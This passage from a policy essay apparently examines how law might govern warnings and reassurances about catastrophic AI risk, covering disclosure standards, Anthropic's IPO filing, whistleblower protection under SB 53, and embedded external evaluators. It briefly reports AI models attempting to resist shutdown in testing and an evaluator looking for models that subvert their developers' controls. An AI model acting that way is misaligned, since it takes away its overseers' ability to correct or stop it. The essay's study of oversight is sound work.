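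These factors suit early warnings well. Li's warning was easy to act on and could save lives, so one laboratory result was enough evidence to justify sharing it privately. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* makes a similar argument about health claims for breakfast cereals, which carried little risk if wrong and brought the public a large benefit if right. It warns that stricter demands for evidence hold back true claims.

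The FTC treats evidence that appears after a claim differently depending on the charge. A company that had no basis for its claim has broken the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the agency often won't sue in that case. If the charge is that the claim was false, later evidence counts. An accuracy rule for warnings could combine these ideas by allowing later evidence only in a speaker's defence. The doctor in the earlier example who said in April 2020 that the virus was airborne could then have cited the WHO's change of position. An official could not have used the *AI 2027* writers' grading of their own forecasts as proof that they had misled people.

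A rule like this permits reasonable claims that later prove unfounded, such as praise for ivermectin in early 2021 that relied on a study since withdrawn. It also protects lucky guesses, including Giuliani's last earthquake warning.

### Knowledge and good faith

The hardest choice is how much the state must prove about the speaker's state of mind. The table assumes that speakers must prove that a good-faith exception applies to them, as American courts usually require of anyone who claims an exception. In SB 53, California's legislature left open who must prove the exception.

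| | Knowledge requirement | Good-faith exception |
|---|---|---|
| What has to be proved | The state proves that the speaker knew the statement was false | The speaker proves that she was honest and reasonable |
| If the evidence is evenly balanced | She goes free | She pays |
| Falsehoods let through | Careless and wishful ones, as well as lies nobody can prove | Honest mistakes with a reasonable basis |
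| How the rule can go wrong | Companies avoid tests that might give them unwelcome knowledge | A judge treats the majority's view as the only reasonable one |

Adding a knowledge requirement to California's law on COVID-19 advice would have protected every doctor who believed what she told her patients. A good-faith exception would have been only slightly better than none, because the doctor who contradicted the WHO in April 2020 would have had to persuade her board that she was reasonable at a time when most of its expert witnesses would have disagreed with her.

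A knowledge requirement works badly for companies that make reassuring claims about their own products. A developer that announced, without testing, that its model could not help anyone build a biological weapon would escape penalty because it did not know the claim was false. A middle option is recklessness, which means making a statement despite being aware of a serious chance that it is false. Since 1964, American public officials have had to prove at least that much to win a libel case over their official conduct. The developer would probably be reckless, because companies that make powerful models know why such tests exist, but an honest doctor who had read the aerosol studies would not be. Whichever standard lawmakers choose, they should state that the burden of proof is on the government. Otherwise a speaker with a little evidence for her claim may still lose.

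### Forecasts, warnings and share offerings

In the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements such as profit forecasts. A safe harbour is a provision that shields anyone who meets its conditions. *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012), a law review comment, lists three ways for a public company to qualify. The company can attach meaningful warnings about what might make the forecast wrong, the forecast can be immaterial, or the buyer can fail to prove that the company knew it was false. PolicyRisk's summary of the statute confirms that the person suing must prove knowledge.

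Because any one of the three conditions is enough, Horwich concludes in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that suitable warnings protect even a forecast the company knew was false. The law review comment argues for a narrower reading that would protect investors better. If Horwich is right, the safe harbour is a poor model for AI risk, because a company could publish an estimate it did not believe and escape liability by adding cautions. A rule that protected any statement with a caution attached would have protected people who said the virus was airborne while acknowledging that the WHO disagreed, but it would also have protected people who attached cautions to claims they knew were false.

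Congress excluded initial public offerings, a company's first sale of shares to the public, from the PSLRA's safe harbor for forecasts. The usual explanation is that such a company has no public record of forecasts for investors to check, and its managers know far more than the buyers do. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, observes that companies going public do not share their projections, and finds this unsurprising. This is some of the best available evidence that people say less when they lose legal protection, though companies may have other reasons to keep projections private. Courts still protect forecasts under a doctrine called "bespeaks caution" if the company gave enough warning and did not intend to deceive. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that the doctrine also covers private companies.

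Companies going public therefore have good reason to list everything that might go wrong. Leaving out a risk can bring a lawsuit, but a shareholder who loses money can hardly complain about a danger the company described. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 is an extreme example. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). The risk section runs to 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). However, the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common.

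The filing's best-known sentence mentions concerns "within our organization" and among outside researchers that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without proper safeguards. It does not give a probability or indicate whether the company shares the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports that, the month before the filing, a researcher had left Anthropic with a public warning and a colleague had put the chance of extinction above 10 per cent. The State of AI predicted that if the filing played down the danger, a senior safety researcher still working there would be on record contradicting it. Anthropic avoided that by acknowledging the concern,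 but an investor would learn more from Amodei's range and the reasons for it than from that sentence.

Anthropic's heavy warnings did not hurt its share sale. The company raised $81.3 billion in November, and its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on their first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026). So securities law probably does encourage over-warning, or at least long lists that do not separate likely dangers from remote ones. Anthropic is imperfect evidence, because it had been warning about AI for years and might have included many of these warnings anyway.

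A warning can also mislead by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, because the company had treated security failures as a future risk after discovering one. Anthropic seems to have avoided that mistake, since DMNews quotes the filing as disclosing that Anthropic's models had shown "attempts to resist shutdown" in testing.

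### Speakers, documents and materiality

A rule that covered only sellers' claims about their own products would have exempted Li and the BMJ, but it would also have exempted people who promoted false cures without selling them.

A rule limited to one type of document can leave out the people most at risk. The strict liability in Omnicare's case applies to registration statements, which the people most endangered by a product may never read. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and calls for a second prospectus for the public. Even so, a filing for investors can expose false statements made elsewhere. DMNews reports that Anthropic told investors its most capable models could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. If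 it told customers that the models could not do this, an attorney general could compare the two statements.

A materiality requirement limits a rule to errors that matter to the audience. In Omnicare's case, the test was whether a reasonable investor would probably consider the missing fact important. The FTC's 1983 statement on deception applies a similar test to consumers. This requirement would have helped Li more than any other, because his mistake about the type of coronavirus did not change the precautions his classmates needed. But it lets companies tell small lies that no single reader would act on, and officials have to decide whose decisions count. For example, the difference between SARS and a related virus would have been material to a laboratory developing a test.

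### Free-speech limits

The US First Amendment rules out the broadest rules against false statements. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a Californian water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and prosecutors charged him under a law that made such lies a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck the law down by six votes to three, although no single opinion had a majority. Four justices concluded that a statement does not lose constitutional protection just because it is false. They distinguished laws against fraud and perjury, which target lies that cause further harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, would have accepted more laws against lying, but he warned against letting the government police falsehoods in subjects such as history and the social sciences. Appeals courts later relied on the case to strike down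 bans on false campaign statements in Minnesota and Ohio.

A law that penalised anyone for false statements about AI risk would therefore probably fail. Legislatures have much more freedom to regulate commercial speech, and they can ban it outright when it is misleading, but it is hard to decide where commercial speech ends. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's highest court held that Nike's press releases and letters defending conditions in its suppliers' factories were commercial speech. The US Supreme Court agreed to review the case, then dismissed it without deciding the question. By the California court's reasoning, an AI company's assurances about its own testing are commercial speech, but an executive's forecast about AI in general is much closer to political debate.

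Recent rulings have made two other designs riskier. One is a rule that treats reassuring statements more strictly than alarming ones because companies gain more from reassurance. Judges distrust laws that favour one side of a dispute, and the Supreme Court's conversion therapy ruling and Judge Shubb's injunction for Pierre Kory, both from 2026, show how strong that distrust has become. The other is compulsory disclosure. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as misinformation, because the requirement forced them to speak on contested subjects. Courts are more tolerant of rules that make a seller add plain facts to its own claims.

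### A model clause

Kagan gave an example that shows a gap in the law on opinions. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague doubts it, the company may leave out the doubt, "even if the minority position ultimately proved correct". That is reasonable for investors, who don't expect unanimity. But the junior colleague may be the one giving the early warning, so a rule on catastrophic risk should require disclosure of her view. The clause below does this and puts the burden of proof on the state.

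One possible rule would cover public estimates, in numbers or in words such as "very low", that a large frontier developer or its authorised speaker makes of the catastrophic risk from the developer's own models. Within 14 days of making an estimate, the developer would have to publish the main evidence for it or state that it rests on personal judgement. The developer would also have to publish any materially different estimate that someone who assessed the risk had given it in writing, with the main reason but without that person's name. It could withhold details that would help someone cause harm. An estimate would not breach the rule just because it proved wrong or most experts disagreed with it. To obtain a penalty, the state would have to prove that the speaker did not hold the estimate, or that the developer knowingly or recklessly left out something the rule required it to disclose.

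Suppose an executive tells a podcast there is a 20 per cent chance that her company's models will contribute to a catastrophe within five years. She bases this on her own judgement and on tests in which the newest model found previously unknown software flaws. Her head of risk assessment had put the chance at 3 per cent in writing, because the company's safeguards had stopped most attempts at misuse. The company would publish both figures and the reasons for each. It would face no penalty if five years passed without a catastrophe, or if most experts thought the true figure was 1 per cent. It would face a penalty if she had told her board the chance was 2 per cent and invented the larger figure to win rules that would burden smaller competitors.

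The podcast audience might never see the second figure, but the company would know exactly what it had to do, which is easier than guessing whether a court would find her estimate reasonable. The clause would not cover Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 per cent, because that concerns AI in general.

Suppose the company's system card describes the risk of catastrophic misuse as very low. Seven people assessed the model and six agreed. The seventh, the most junior, wrote that she had got around the safeguards in two afternoons and considered the risk moderate. The Omnicare ruling would probably have allowed the company to leave her view out. The clause would require it to publish her rating and her reason, but not her method, on the day of release or within two weeks. The company could then explain any mistake she had made. If she was right, outside researchers would know where to look before criminals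 had months to find the same weakness.

A company could avoid the clause if managers discouraged testers from putting objections in writing, or if it called its safeguards "robust" without estimating any risk. If nobody at the company had found the weakness, as nobody at OpenAI knew of the flaw in its sandbox, it could publish an incorrect card without breaking the rule. The state might also struggle to defend paragraph 2 after *X Corp. v. Bonta*, since one tester's rating is closer to an opinion than to a plain fact.

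## Deciding who judges and how mistakes are undone

Even a well-worded rule depends on the people who apply it. In most of the pandemic cases, speakers had little chance of overturning a mistaken verdict. Six procedures could have helped, though each has a drawback.

| Procedure | What it could have changed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge | Lead Stories would not have heard the BMJ's appeal against its own rating | Decisions take longer, and someone has to pay the judge |
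| Notice and time to correct | Li Wenliang dropped the word SARS within an hour, so the police would have had little left to penalise | False claims keep circulating in the meantime |
| A label in place of removal | Posts calling the virus man-made would have stayed up with a note that investigations continued | Some readers ignore labels, and a wrong label still misleads |
| An expiry date on verdicts | Facebook's 80 entries would have lapsed unless Meta renewed them | Correct verdicts need renewing too |
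| Scheduled re-review | Twitter's moderators might have learned that the WHO had accepted airborne spread | Staff recheck many claims that have not changed |
| An appeal against the rule itself | A user could have challenged Facebook's entry on the virus's origin, not just a moderator's use of it | Many wronged speakers never appeal |

An independent judge also needs independent evidence. Taiwan's judges, for example, usually took the health agency's word as the truth.

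Advance notice works for a company with a report on its website, because readers lose little by waiting a few weeks for a correction. It works badly on social media because posts are seen so quickly. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) estimated in *The Half-Life of a Tweet* that a typical tweet gets half its views in about 80 minutes, so even a day's notice would let most of the audience see a false claim before it was corrected.

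Across the 21 experiments combined in Martel and Rand's *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), warnings reduced belief in false headlines by about 28 per cent and willingness to share them by about 25 per cent. A mistaken label presumably does similar damage to a true claim, though people can still read the claim.

### Expiry dates and re-review

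An expiry date ends a verdict unless somebody renews it, while a scheduled re-review leaves the verdict in force by default. That difference would have mattered at Meta, which declined the Oversight Board's request to reassess its list.

A good rule needs both a fixed review date and a requirement to review whenever a major health authority changes its position. On 8 February 2021, Facebook banned the claim that the virus was man-made, and it lifted the ban on 26 May. A review after three months would have fallen on about 10 May and ended the ban 16 days sooner at best. A review triggered by a change in position would have started on 30 March, when the WHO's director-general said all hypotheses remained open, 57 days before Facebook acted. Matthew Knight was suspended only 19 days after the WHO's change, so a quarterly review would have come in time only by luck.

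The cost is modest for a large company. Reviewing 80 claims every three months means 320 reviews a year. If each took two working days, three full-time employees could do them all. Most would take far less time, because claims such as the one that vaccines contain microchips are quick to recheck. A greater risk is that promoters of a false claim could present a lapsed verdict as vindication, so the authority should explain why it let an entry lapse.

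The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House, has a version of both safeguards. It would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days and a final one after 90. The secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding "based on the facts as they exist at the time of renewal". These orders restrict models rather than statements, but Facebook could have used the same design for its list.

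### Community Notes

Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter) uses volunteers instead of an official judge. They write short notes about posts and rate one another's notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Twitter launched the system in 2021 as Birdwatch, and Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explained the method in *Birdwatch*.

A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The software looks for the numbers that best predict all the ratings from one formula:

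rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, *i*ᵤ measures how generous the rater is, and *i*ₙ measures how helpful people in general find the note. The numbers *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which the software infers from who tends to agree with whom. Under X's published rules, a note has generally needed an *i*ₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

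An invented example shows why this differs from a vote. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, everyone is equally generous (*i*ᵤ is 0), and there are two camps with viewpoints of +1 and −1. Ninety people in the first camp rate a note helpful, and ten in the second rate it unhelpful. Predicting 1 for the first camp and 0 for the second requires an *i*ₙ of 0.3 and an *f*ₙ of 0.5. The note has 90 per cent approval, but X doesn't show it. A second note has 80 per cent approval in each camp, which gives it an *i*ₙ of 0.6 and an *f*ₙ of 0, so X does show it. The real calculation also penalises large values, and *i*ₙ more heavily than *f*ₙ, so a note gets credit for general helpfulness only when viewpoints cannot explain its ratings.

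The notes that pass this test are usually right. In a 2024 study in the medical journal JAMA, Matthew Allen and colleagues examined 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccination and judged 97.5 per cent entirely accurate. But the notes dated from 2022 and 2023, when the evidence on the vaccines was extensive, so we can infer little from the result about how volunteers would have handled claims of airborne spread in April 2020.

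The main weakness of volunteer-written notes on X is delay. In *Collaboratively adding context to social media posts reduces the sharing of false news* (2024), Renault, Restrepo Amariles and Troussel found that adding a note cut retweets by almost half and made authors 80 per cent more likely to delete the post. They concluded that notes probably still appear too slowly to reduce the spread of misleading posts by much. Coverage is also poor. In *Rated Not Helpful* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes, and found that X was not showing those notes to all users on 209 of the posts. The group chose the posts and judged the notes itself, and it had been in a legal dispute with X, so the true share may be lower.

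The poor coverage of X's Community Notes partly benefits early warnings, because when the two political camps disagree about a claim, neither can get a note attached to it. But the formula for showing notes measures agreement rather than truth, and people who disagree about politics can share a mistake. If the system had existed in April 2020, a note quoting the WHO's "FACT CHECK" under a post about airborne spread might well have won support from both camps. X also normally locks a note's status two weeks after a volunteer writes it, so that note could have stayed up after the WHO changed its position.

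In 2025 Meta adopted a similar system in the United States, at first using X's published algorithm. Unlike the fact-checkers' ratings it replaced, a note on Facebook or Instagram does not reduce a post's reach, so a mistaken note does less harm than a mistaken rating did. In September 2025 Meta said its volunteers had written 15,000 notes, but that it had published only 6 per cent of them, or about 900.

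### Protected dissent at the nuclear regulator

Employees of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, can file a formal written challenge to an agency position when they think the agency has made a mistake about safety. This challenge, called a Differing Professional Opinion, is handled in stages.

1. The employee first raises the concern with a supervisor, and the two try to settle it informally.
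2. If that fails, the employee submits a statement of the agency's position, the reasons for disagreeing and the possible consequences.
3. A programme manager checks that the complaint qualifies, which excludes matters such as personnel disputes, and passes it to the head of the responsible office.
4. The office head appoints a panel, normally of three people, and chooses one of them from names the employee has suggested.
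5. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report. The office head then gives a decision with reasons.
6. The employee can appeal, usually to the agency's most senior career official.
7. The agency publishes a summary, and the employee can ask it to release the full file.

The employee does not have to be right or persuade a majority to get a reasoned answer. But the agency's position stands in the meantime, and the person who decides often runs the office that took that position.

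The process can be slow. Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, warned in the early 1990s that the agency was underestimating the danger from cracked steam generator tubes. In 2001 the agency's advisory committee on reactor safety found merit in some of his concerns, a year after a tube failed at the Indian Point plant in New York. Michael Peck, an inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued in 2013 that the plant should not run until its owner showed it could withstand shaking from nearby faults. The agency rejected his opinion and then his appeal, which took more than a year. The rejection doesn't show that the process failed, because an agency that considers dissent fairly will still reject much of it.

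NRC staff file only a handful of these opinions a year, in an agency with several thousand employees. The agency forbids retaliation, but its internal *Study of Reprisal and Chilling Effect for Raising Mission-Related Concerns and Differing Views* (2018) found that some employees who had spoken up believed they had suffered for it, and that fear of reprisal discouraged others. These beliefs don't prove that managers retaliated, but they matter almost as much for early warnings, because an employee who expects retaliation stays quiet even if none would have followed.

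### What an AI company's employees can report

California's SB 53 protects some dissenters at frontier developers without requiring them to be right. The text the Legislature passed covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. An engineer with one worrying test result could meet that standard even if most of her colleagues disagreed. A hunch about a model that does not exist yet might not be specific enough.

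The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths from stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), injuries from a loss of control, and catastrophes. A salesperson who came across the same test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

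The rule also limits a covered employee's audience to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who has the power to investigate or correct the problem. It excludes journalists, outside scientists and the public. A rule like this would not have covered Li Wenliang's message to his former classmates, even though they were the people who needed the warning.

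If a company punishes a covered employee, she must show that her report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same without the report. A judge deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider the effect on other employees who might speak up.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that there is a danger or a violation. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and report every quarter to its officers and directors, except any the employee has accused. But SB 53 does not require a panel, a reasoned decision or an appeal, so a company could investigate, find nothing and close the case without answering the employee's argument. The NRC's procedure would fill that gap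 at little expense, and a developer with a few hundred safety staff has enough experts to form a panel.

The confidential summaries that large developers send California about models they use internally have a similar weakness, because an early warning in one could go unread. The state limits access to officials who need to know and exempts the summaries from public records requests. This secrecy makes candour easier, since a company can report a doubt without alarming customers or inviting a lawsuit over a public statement. However, SB 53 orders the state's emergency services office to review incident reports but does not say that anyone must review the summaries, and the office's annual public report covers only incidents. The FRONTIER Act would require an official to review summaries of this kind.

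### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators can test a company's statements without making all its records public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. It said it could not share everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, but that evaluators could publish reasoned conclusions instead. The six METR staff can publish without an Anthropic veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic", 2026). Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

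The first results show how much that exception can cover. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, which forecasters used in November, came from this kind of access. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but readers still have to take METR's word for the conclusions. METR did have the right to disclose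 that Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

METR also used its access to disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted the company's view that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Readers could see both views, and nobody had to decide which organization was misinforming the public.

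The evaluators could also compare a public statement with its private version. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveats that this figure was more likely too high than too low and that the true one might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which outsiders could not have known without seeing the private report. A short published comment corrected the impression within three months, and nobody had to prove bad faith.

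OpenAI's programme is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

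*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms Apollo announced. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can also request a delay before publication, which matters more for a warning than for an ordinary research paper because a warning becomes less useful with time.

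Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it does not keep that promise, and researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This matters because an evaluator who can see only agreed material is less likely to find an unexpected problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in making this argument because it wanted this kind of work, but the dates support the argument.

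Both programmes also depend on the companies' consent. The FRONTIER Act would make outside assessment compulsory for the very largest developers, and an official could order a review of any redaction that looked too broad. The reviewer could read the full report and would have 30 days to decide. This is better than letting a company decide for itself what to keep secret, although the official would face pressure from companies and might know less about the technology than they do.

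### Assessors who can lose their licence

Under the bill, the commerce department would license the assessors. Each assessor would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. It would also have seven days to report any new information that invalidated an earlier finding or made something the developer had told the government inaccurate or misleading. Facebook's list had no such trigger for review. The requirement would also fill a gap in SB 53, which does not expressly require companies to correct old statements.

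The bill would penalise false reassurance by requiring the department to revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified failed to reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits did not outweigh its catastrophic risk. The assessor could keep the licence only by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the model failed because the developer did not carry out that remedy. The bill makes no exception for an assessor that worked carefully and missed a flaw nobody could have found. Its good-faith exception protects developers' statements, not assessors.

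This would give assessors a reason to over-warn. Suppose, as an invented example, that losing the licence would be 20 times as bad for an assessor as annoying a client with an unnecessary warning. If *p* is the chance that a problem is real, warning is the better choice for the assessor when 20 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1 in 21, just under 5 per cent. The assessor would then report problems that it thought probably didn't exist, and about 95 per cent of its most marginal warnings would be false alarms.

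Other pressures discourage warnings. The developer chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor known for raising alarms may lose business to a more relaxed competitor. A long list of vague dangers, like the risk section of a share offering, would not protect an assessor's licence, because the assessor must have identified the relevant failure and recommended an adequate fix. The bill also bans knowing misrepresentations, and it shields licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so fear of being sued would give them little extra reason to warn. An assessor could still protect itself with a long list of specific problems and expensive remedies. The likely result is more warnings overall, but fewer about problems that would be expensive for an important client to fix.

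An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary decided that the danger was too urgent to wait. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the secretary would have to justify the suspension at an expedited hearing. But courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, so a mistaken warning might stop a company's work for weeks.

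A better licence rule would judge assessors on whether their work was careful given the evidence they had at the time. An assessor would still lose its licence for skipping an obvious test or hiding a result, but not for missing a flaw like the one in OpenAI's sandbox if no reasonable test would have found it. The department could also publish each assessor's record of warnings and what became of them, which would show who warns too readily and who is too cautious about warning.

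Forecasts on points that outsiders can check would help too, such as whether anyone will defeat a particular safeguard within six months. The Brier score, a common method, is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If an assessor honestly forecasts a 5 per cent chance, her expected score is 0.0475. If she exaggerates it to 50 per cent, her score is 0.25 whatever happens. But if she says zero, her expected score is 0.05, barely worse than for the honest forecast. Scoring would therefore discourage over-warning much more than false reassurance about rare dangers, so the department would still need the threat to the licence.
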